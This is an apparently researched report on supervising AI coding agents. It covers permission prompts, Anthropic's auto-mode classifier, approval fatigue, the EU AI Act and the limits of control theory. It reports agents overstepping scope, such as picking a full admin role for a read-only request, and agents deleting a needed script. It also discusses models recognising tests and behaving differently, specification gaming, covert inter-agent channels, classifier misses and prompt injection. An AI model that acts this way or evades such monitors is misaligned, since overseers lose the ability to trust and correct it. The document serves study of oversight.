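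The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing a default. The testers' own projects were not at stake, and a developer who sees a command aimed at their production database may well check it more carefully. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Without that rate, nobody can calculate g-mean² or tell how much harmless work the classifier would have held up in these sessions.

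The commands also looked dangerous by themselves, unlike the deletion of the export script, which was dangerous only because of a scheduled job that the supervisor alone knew about. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people compare with a classifier when they have relevant knowledge that the classifier lacks.

### Handing the approvals to a classifier

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains how the automated check works. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive one can't sway the decision, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Similarly, in the AISI test, a monitor missed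 more violations when it also read the chain of thought.

A fast filter first answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured both versions on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
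| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets more than twice as many unauthorised actions through. Anthropic accepts this because a tool that keeps blocking harmless commands would lead users to switch the checks off again. The 17% figure is the most relevant to a supervisor but also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

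When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the reason to the agent, which usually either finds a safer way to proceed without interrupting the user or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked this because the role didn't match the request. A tired reviewer could easily have approved that role, since it did give access to the billing data.

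In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but mistook something the user had said for permission. A request to "clean up" is a typical example because its scope is unclear. In the repository, the classifier could detect that the agent never searched for the second script's name, but it would not receive the results of the first search.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the rate as 81%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and no human reviewers were tested on the same requests, so the result is better evidence about the effect of ambiguity than about whether to prefer human reviewers or the classifier.

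Evidence from real use is more favourable to auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the systems flag one mode more readily than the other.

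Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stopped all 720 attempts to hijack each of three models through planted instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

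Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. New interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier post, the company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been checking every action carefully.

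### Approving commands, rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though the earlier post put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The tester experiment does make habit a likely explanation.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Several differences could account for this. A task has one plan but may have hundreds of prompts. A plan describes a purpose in ordinary language, so the supervisor can compare it with what they wanted. Rejecting a plan also doesn't waste any finished work. People may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult.

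What supervisors notice also depends on what the screen shows them. The *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) survey finds that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. The *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) study examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically and 31 in which the prompt had given too little information to judge by (some reports fall into both groups). A command that runs a script, for example, can look routine whatever the script does to the files. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often uninformative prompts are harmless.

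Many users respond by turning the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading this behaviour as trust. Someone who repeatedly clicks "allow" may be tired or just want to keep working, so a tool shouldn't infer that they want the same decision made in future. The study recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

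This suggests that supervisors should focus mostly on the plan and the few irreversible actions. Answering 100 prompts at six seconds each takes ten minutes. In the same time, a supervisor could read a plan for four minutes and spend two minutes on each of three irreversible actions. In the repository case, a plan that named both scripts would have let the supervisor mention the Sunday job before anything was lost.

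The 39% doesn't show that people are good at finding danger in plans, though. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another design, and no experiment has planted a dangerous step in a plan to see how many people catch it. A good plan also helps only if the agent follows it, so someone or something still has to compare the agent's work with the plan, as in the trajectory review discussed earlier for slow drift.

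### What changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code. Among new users, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, as The Decoder reported. Blockchain News gives the rest of the comparison:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% (by about 750 sessions) |
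| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users thus give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Once they switch off approval prompts, they can no longer step in by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead. The agent no longer waits for their answer and carries on until they notice something wrong.

Whether the second arrangement gives better oversight depends on how many of the interruptions come in time. These figures don't show that, or what would have happened without the interruptions. According to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves once they knew the product. People still using it after 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with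 automation from the beginning.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Their answers fall into four kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
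| Control beforehand | Wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, limited the agent's autonomy | They knew little about how the agent worked |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs or reasoning, stopped the agent if it seemed stuck | Corrections during a task often failed |
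| Later review | Read the changes, ran tests, asked for repairs | The code was unfamiliar, and each repair meant another review |

Live monitoring was rare. Most participants never actively looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. When participants suspected a problem, it was often because the agent had been running unusually long. One developer had found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, and so would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

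Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip live monitoring because they assigned small tasks. This is reasonable, since an hour spent dividing up the work can save more than an hour of watching. But it may not work for agents that run for hours on a single task, which have become much more common since the interviews.

The developers paid the most attention during later review, and they were more thorough when more was at stake. One participant read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. In either case, the code was hard to read because the developers hadn't written it. One spent a long time looking for where to change a font size.

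To save time, developers took four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd. In areas they didn't know, they trusted the agent, and sometimes compared it with a second agent. One developer, who had released a feature in Go, a language new to them, said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit".

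Each of these shortcuts is sensible most of the time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call them necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But a supervisor using any of the first three would have missed the problem in the repository. The agent did what anyone would expect from a plan to remove unused scripts, the tests passed, and nothing in the closing message looked odd. Checking whether two agents agreed would not have helped either, because neither would have had information about the Sunday job.

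Developers who review an agent's code can also miss what the agent did while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an action may never appear in the finished code, as when an agent changes a setting on another machine. Researchers know little about whether developers who check code carefully also check actions carefully.

The interview sample is small and unusual. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all of them were frequent users at a time when agents were less capable. The categories were also shaped by the researchers' decision to ask about oversight before, during and after the agent's work. The study is good evidence that these practices exist, but it can't show how common they are or how many errors each one catches.

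### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of automation* (1983), which argues that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about its current state. The operator is then least prepared when the machine fails and someone has to take over.

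A person using an agent to get work done must also judge each of its requests, follow a plan with many steps and foresee side effects. Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Supervisors are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion first pulls their own judgement towards it. Mitchell and colleagues expect that months without practice will erode the expertise supervisors need to notice errors.

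Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Users then become less likely to review carefully, so their approvals become even less informative. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has already occurred in any particular agent.

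Passi and Singh put more of the blame on design in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a supervisor needs knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and a chance to intervene in time. Companies mostly provide the last of these, because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. However, the chance to intervene is of little use to supervisors who can't tell when they should.

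Passi and Singh give an example of how hard such an account is to produce. A system of five agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. They therefore want interfaces that show a few informative cues instead of everything. In a biology laboratory they observed, a researcher checked an agent's analysis of a walking fly by plotting the positions of the fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so the researcher could spot some kinds of error at a glance.

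Checking only the result can miss errors in the method. In the same laboratory, an agent had to compare the speed of a group of flies with a light on and with it off. Its answer was within the permitted margin, but it had measured one fly to represent the whole group. The researchers found this only when they went through the agent's steps. A more reliable agent would make such errors less often, but Passi and Singh argue that it would also be harder to supervise, because people who rarely see a failure stop looking for one.

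The short-term claim, that approval fatigue makes supervisors catch fewer problems, has good support. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell by more than two-thirds over a session. The claim that supervisors lose their skills over months has weaker support, because it rests on self-reports and on studies of other activities, such as essay writing. The papers are also less independent than they look, since Samir Passi is an author of both and of the interview study.

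Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The distinction is persuasive, but people do seem to adapt in some ways, since experienced users interrupt more in the usage data. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better tools will solve the problem, and answer that explanations can be wrong and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

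Anthropic's case for automated review rests on the same facts. People approve nearly everything and many have switched the checks off, so the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no review at all. Fatigue also doesn't affect a classifier. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, so people can save their attention for what does.

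The two sides disagree about what happens to the supervisor afterwards. In auto mode, the user may have nothing to approve until the agent asks for permission after a block, or until repeated blocks bring back manual approval. By then the agent may have been working for hours, and the user has to make a difficult decision about work they haven't followed, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony. Manual approval has the same problem, because a person who has clicked through 50 prompts without reading them hasn't followed the work either. A long-term comparison of the two groups would help settle this, but Anthropic's experiment covered only single sessions.

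Several proposed remedies would work with either arrangement. A supervisor can write down what they expect before seeing the agent's recommendation, which guards against anchoring. An organisation can rotate reviewers, give them regular practice without AI, and avoid appointing someone who benefits from a quick approval. It can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements amount to workplace surveillance and that managers might misuse them to judge performance.

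### What the law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, intervene in its operation, and override, reverse or disregard what it produces.

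These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

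Most coding agents fall outside Article 14, since tidying a repository is not a high-risk use. An agent that checks loan applications for a bank could fall within it. The article requires oversight by people, so the bank couldn't comply with a classifier alone, but it could use one to choose which cases people review first.

The article describes what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum success rate. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect tension between these duties and developers' time-saving shortcuts. A reviewer might have the training, the information and a working stop button and still approve 19 out of 20 dangerous actions at the end of a long session, as Anthropic's testers did. A bank could plant errors to test whether its reviewers catch them, before a real error affects a customer.

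## Which assumptions of classical control theory fail for these agents?

A bank has to test its reviewers with planted errors because nobody can prove in advance that they will keep an agent on its goal. Control engineers can often give such proofs for their systems. For example, the designer of a car's cruise control can show, before anyone drives the car, that its speed will settle close to the chosen value on any ordinary hill. The proof depends on assumptions about the car, the speedometer and the hill. Most of the corresponding assumptions fail for a tool-using agent, but a weaker claim usually still holds, and some of these weaker claims are useful to a supervisor.

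### A known and stable system

The designer of a cruise control has equations for how the car responds to the throttle and can rely on that response staying the same, so they can calculate a correction before applying it. Nobody has such equations for a language model, and a provider may replace the model between tasks.

An agent can also change how it works in the middle of a task. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse an AI agent that controls a physical system and may adjust its own settings, switch strategies, call tools, rearrange its workflow and revise its objective. Their proofs use a Lyapunov function, a measure of deviation that behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so if it keeps shrinking towards zero, the system settles. Suppose it shrinks at a rate of at least γ while the agent changes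 nothing about itself. Each kind of change uses up part of that margin, and the system is guaranteed to settle if

γ > L_θρ + L_dη + βτ̄ + ln ν_σ ÷ τ_σ + ln ν_c ÷ τ_c

The terms on the right represent the effects of adjusting settings, revising the objective, delay, switching strategies and rearranging the workflow. In the last two, ν is the largest factor by which one change can raise the measure of deviation, and τ is the average time between changes. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget. For example, suppose γ is 1 per minute and each switch of strategy at most doubles the measure of deviation. If the agent changes nothing else, it has to keep each strategy for more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 minutes (about 42 seconds) on average. If delays use up half the budget, that time doubles.

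In one of the paper's simulations, both strategies were stable by themselves, but switching between them too quickly made the system unstable. The formula required 1.30 seconds between switches, but the system remained stable down to about 1.2 seconds. The formula is therefore slightly conservative, and a system that switches faster than it allows may still be stable.

The simulated system has two physical variables and known equations. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for a language-model agent, and their analysis leaves out misunderstandings of language. A supervisor can't calculate the budget of the repository agent. The qualitative advice that an agent with slow tools should change its plan less often is still sensible. A supervisor can measure how one version of a model behaves on one kind of task, but has to repeat the measurement when the version changes.

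### A state of fixed size

The classical rank test assumes a state of fixed size, so an engineer knows how many readings to take and when the test is complete. In the repository example, the state consisted of two numbers, so two readings were enough to recover the drift and the number of missing files. A language model's state grows with every token, as Bhargava and colleagues point out. The context window eventually limits its length, but a window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can still hold 10^500,000 different texts. When the harness compresses the conversation, much of that state disappears in a single step.

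Bhargava and colleagues list two further differences from the systems that engineers usually describe with differential equations. First, text is discrete, so a supervisor can't make an instruction 1% stronger the way a driver can press the pedal slightly harder. Second, each new token comes either from the model or from outside, never from both at once. A written correction therefore takes effect only when the model next reads it, whereas a driver can steer while the car is moving.

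A complete record still determines the agent's state if no context is hidden. For control, sampling can still estimate which of a few broad outcomes an instruction can produce, within the limits described earlier.

### Measurement that does not change behaviour

A speedometer has practically no effect on a car's speed, so its readings also describe how the car behaves when nobody is looking at the dial. Tests of a language model may not show how it behaves outside them, because the model may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

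Newer figures are higher, although they measure different things. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20% to 80%, over the course of training, in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested. It also reports how well 12 models sorted 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

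This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, which is different from wondering unprompted whether they are being tested. The score also depends on who wrote the transcripts. The models tended to judge that transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 came from real use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in their judgements of real work. Li and colleagues correct for this.

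A supervisor can't rely on the agent to mention that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for this suspicion in the activations of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, at least one layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and what the activations indicated about a prompt was barely correlated with what the model wrote. Picking the best layer inflates the AUROC, and the probe may partly respond to the style of benchmark questions. But pushing the activations in the direction the study had found made the models mention being tested more often, so the direction has some connection to what they say about it.

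*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports more reassuring measurements, with visible evaluation awareness below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. How often a model voices a suspicion that it is being tested probably depends heavily on the test as well as the model.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got better safety scores, and others in which altering the relevant activations changed how often a model complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a reasoning model behaved much the same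 whether or not it said it was being tested. In May 2026, Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8 but considers the trend worth watching. In June, it described Claude Mythos 5's awareness as significant and not always verbalized.

If a model behaves well only in the tests it recognises, test results can be badly misleading. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and 1% of the tests it mistakes for real tasks, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the true one. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

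A test result is best understood as applying only to situations that the model can't tell apart from the test. Monitoring real work helps because the supervisor then measures the behaviour they care about, but a model may also behave differently if it knows it is being monitored.

### Disturbances without aims

A gust of wind has no purpose, so engineers can treat it as random noise or assume a limit on its strength. Random disturbances largely cancel out. After 100 one-unit pushes in random directions, a system is typically about 10 units from where it started, whereas an opponent who always pushes the same way moves it 100 units.

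An agent that reads web pages and emails faces adversarial disturbances, because attackers write instructions for it to find. Engineers have methods for handling worst-case disturbances, but these usually require a limit on the disturbance's size, and text has no suitable measure of size. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and adding a thousand irrelevant words may change nothing.

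The alternative is to limit what the agent and its opponent can do. *Stable Agentic Control* (2026) does this for a system that defends computer networks. The language model uses deterministic tools, and the software restricts it to finite lists of actions. A machine-checked proof covers controllability, observability from the available sensors, and input-to-state stability, which means that a limited disturbance can cause only a limited deviation. According to the abstract, which the French aerospace network NAE reprinted, the proof holds for any controller or adversary from the lists. It does not cover attacks that nobody listed. Shell commands are also much harder to list in advance than security settings, so this approach suits narrow jobs better than general coding.

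### A target that can be measured

Classical control theory assumes that a goal can be expressed as a value and compared with a measurement. Cruise control, for example, subtracts the actual speed from the chosen speed and acts on the difference. An instruction such as "Clean up the repository" provides no such value. A supervisor can substitute one, such as the share of tests that pass, but feedback then brings the agent closer to the substitute, which may not match what the supervisor wanted. In the repository, all the tests passed even though the export script was gone.

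An agent may also satisfy the substitute in ways the supervisor did not intend, which is called specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models did this slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. An agent that puts more effort into the measured target may therefore get no closer to the intended one.

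Feedback remains useful for parts of the goal that a program can check, such as the requirement that no file outside a given folder has changed. A supervisor can enforce many limits like this but still has to judge the rest of the result, including whether the repository is tidy.

### A known boundary

Classical control theory assumes that the engineer knows every input and output that crosses the system's boundary. If that assumption fails, a proof of stability may leave out the connection that causes instability. An agent with a shell can create connections the engineer didn't account for by starting background processes, writing notes for a later session or contacting other services. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

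Modeling each agent separately leaves out such connections. *The CASE Framework* (2026) finds that recent control-theoretic work on agents models a single agent's loop and does not explain what happens when controlled agents interact. For example, if different agents control the delays, the settings and the switching in Eslami and Yu's budget, each can stay within a reasonable limit while together they exceed the budget, and no single agent can check the total.

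The claim holds only for channels that someone has found and restricted. If software outside the model blocks all network traffic except to one server, the supervisor can test that restriction directly. An instruction not to contact other agents gives much weaker assurance, because it depends on the behaviour the supervisor is trying to control.

### Estimating first and controlling afterwards

Engineers often estimate a system's state from noisy measurements, then control the system as if the estimate were true. By the separation principle, dividing the problem this way is optimal when the system is linear, the noise is bell-shaped (Gaussian), penalties grow with the square of the error, and a single controller remembers everything it has observed. If a supervisor estimates from noisy counts that an agent wrongly deletes two files per cycle, the best correction is the same as if the supervisor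 knew the number was two, although the expected penalty is higher.

Treating the most likely state as certain fails for agents when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In the off-switch game, the agent was almost sure that the script was unused, yet acting as if that were true was worth less than half as much as asking a perfect supervisor. A weaker form of separation between estimation and control still works for a single decision-maker in a POMDP, who can first calculate the belief state and then choose an action based on all of it.

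With two decision-makers who hold different information, even the standard case becomes difficult. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, constructed a problem with just two moves:

1. A number x starts at random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.
2. The first controller sees x exactly and may shift it by any amount u, at a cost of 0.04u².
3. The second controller sees the shifted number with added noise of standard deviation 1, then subtracts its best estimate. The cost is the square of what remains.

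The values 5 and 0.04 are one common choice. The best rules are not linear, even though everything here is linear, quadratic or Gaussian. The best pair of linear rules, in which each controller's move is proportional to what it sees, has an expected cost of about 0.96. If the first controller instead always moves x to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer, the expected cost is about 0.40. Nearly all of that comes from the shift, because the second controller can then almost always tell which of the two values it is looking at.

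The first controller does better because its action both changes the state and informs the second controller. An agent and its supervisor are in a similar position. By choosing to ask, the agent can show the supervisor what it knows, and it may alter what the supervisor sees even when they share aims. A company therefore can't perfect its monitor first and decide afterwards how to act on the alarms, because if the agent learns to respond to the interventions, it will produce different records from the ones the company tested the monitor on.

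Sharing information makes the problem easier. If the second controller could also see x and knew the first controller's rule, it could cancel the number exactly, and the first controller would never need to shift it. Sharing a full record with the supervisor helps in the same way, as long as the supervisor has time to use it.

### Feedback fast enough to matter

A correction has to arrive before the deviation becomes too large to repair. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the model as able to correct itself only through feedback from the harness, and defines control lag as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting a correction to the model. This excludes the time before detection, which can be much longer. The loss of the export script went unnoticed for six days, so even with a control lag of one step, the correction would have come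 six days late.

The supervisor also needs enough different responses. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

By Ashby's law of requisite variety, if an agent can go wrong in 64 ways and the supervisor has four responses, at least 16 different outcomes remain possible. The supervisor would need 64 responses to bring every case to the same outcome. An approval button offers two, while written instructions offer an almost unlimited number, provided that the supervisor knows which one to write. A shutdown is an exception because it ends every case in the same way, but it also stops the agent's useful work.

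The data-rate theorem adds speed to this picture. Tatikonda and Mitter (2004), in *Control Under Communication Constraints*, proved a general version. If a deviation multiplies by a factor *a* greater than 1 at each step, no controller can keep it in check unless it receives, on average,

more than log₂ a bits per step

A deviation that doubles each step therefore needs more than one bit of correction per step. One bit can answer a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the deviation lies in the upper or lower half of its possible range. That halves the range, and the next doubling restores it. Any new disturbance then makes the range grow. Suppose it starts at a width of 1 and disturbances add 0.1 per step:

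| Bits per step | Width after 10 steps | Width after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,126 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Approval prompts carry less information than they seem to. If a supervisor says yes 97% of the time, as Claude Code users do, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits on average. By the theorem, even if every answer were correct, that could contain only deviations that grow by up to about 14% per step. Sending feedback in batches doesn't help much either. A supervisor who checks every ten steps could send more than ten bits at once, which meets the average rate needed for a deviation that doubles each step, but the deviation would be 1,024 times larger by then.

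A supervisor can't use the formulas to calculate how many prompts to answer per hour, because the analogy fails in several ways. Nobody has measured a growth factor for an agent's mistakes, and many mistakes don't multiply at all. In the repository example, two more files went missing each cycle, so the factor was 1 and the theorem's threshold was zero. An agent's deviation is also rarely a single number. Finally, the theorem requires measuring the amount of information about the state, which is hard to do for a sentence such as "a scheduled job uses that script", because its effect depends on the information the model already has.

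They do support a division of labour between people and programs. If mistakes grow slowly and can be undone, a person can check at intervals. If they spread quickly, a program has to enforce limits at every step, and the person chooses those limits beforehand.

### What control theory can still guarantee

Several designs from 2026 keep part of the theory by applying it to a smaller problem than the whole agent. Majumdar considers an agent that has access to many tools but needs only a few for a given kind of task. If k of M tools matter, a learner penalized for each tool it relies on needs an amount of data that grows with k log M to identify them. Going from 10,000 tools to a million then takes only about 1.5 times as much data. A learner that doesn't exploit the small number of relevant tools needs data in proportion to M, so it would need 100 times as much.

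The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The information used to choose tools stays within reasonable limits, and the recorded results average out over time.
- Performance gets measurably worse as the learner moves away from the best choice.
- Irrelevant tools don't closely resemble relevant ones.
- Each relevant tool makes a clear difference.
- A small error in a tool's score causes only a small loss.

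The loss from the model's compression errors, mentioned earlier, comes on top.

Majumdar calls this stability, but the result only limits how far average performance falls short of the best available. It doesn't show that an agent will recover from a particular mistake. The last condition is also close to what a supervisor would want someone to prove. A slight error in scores could make an agent choose "delete" over "archive", with a large and permanent loss. The printed proof that the learner finds exactly the right tools also has a gap. A certain quantity must stay below the penalty λ, but the proof shows only that it stays below a limit of at least 1.25λ. A larger penalty relative to the noise would probably fix this. The requirement of data proportional to M applies to learning from scratch, so a trained model that can read what each tool is for may need less.

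Another approach leaves the model unchanged and controls what it reads. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, uses a small learning program to choose among 729 combinations of settings, including the prompt style, the amount of retrieved material and the number of checks. After each task, the program updates its estimate of which combination works best. Paul argues informally that the average reward should stop falling once the program has tried every combination. The argument also covers a second learning method, provided that it learns slowly enough.

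His own test didn't confirm this. In four runs of 60 tasks each, the reward fell slightly in three and rose slightly in one. A run of 60 tasks covers less than a tenth of the combinations, so the test never met the conditions of the argument. Paul makes the same point and doesn't treat the result as a refutation. The test also used only one small model on one kind of task. Still, a guarantee that begins after at least 729 tasks gives a supervisor little help with the first few hundred.

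Paul also checked whether the program's confidence could be used to decide when to call a person. That confidence averaged 0.14%, although the agent succeeded in about 60% of tasks. The program had divided its confidence among hundreds of combinations that it could barely tell apart, so a harness that asked for help whenever confidence was low would have asked on nearly every task. Paul suggests comparing the two best combinations instead, but hasn't tested this.

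The most cautious design leaves fast decisions to a conventional controller, which reacts within milliseconds. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems such as vehicles and power grids in which a language model supervises this controller, setting a target or a limit every few seconds or minutes. If the model answers late or not at all, the controller keeps the previous setting. Engineers can then treat the model's slowness as an ordinary delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance.

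The argument requires that the fast controller be stable in the face of small disturbances, that the model's error δ rarely exceed a known size, and that the controller's response change in proportion at most:

change in control input ≤ L × size of δ

If L is 2 and the error is at most 0.5, the input changes by at most 1, and the system stays within a corresponding distance of its target. That distance grows with the model's error and with the time between its answers. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because the conditions must be proved separately for each system. They consider the shortage of such stability proofs the field's central open problem.

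The limit on the model's error is the hardest condition to establish, and a limit that holds with high probability may not be enough. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, a model called once a minute has a 45% chance of exceeding it at least once within an hour. Du and Chan therefore also pass the model's output through a safety filter before it takes effect.

A coding agent has no physical controller beneath it, but ordinary software can serve a similar purpose. For example, a fixed program could move every file deleted from the repository to a folder that the agent can't touch and keep it there for 30 days. If the agent wrongly deleted the export script, the Sunday job would still fail, but the supervisor could restore the script on Monday. This protection depends on the program working as designed and covering every way the agent can delete a file. It can't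 undo other kinds of actions, such as sending an email.
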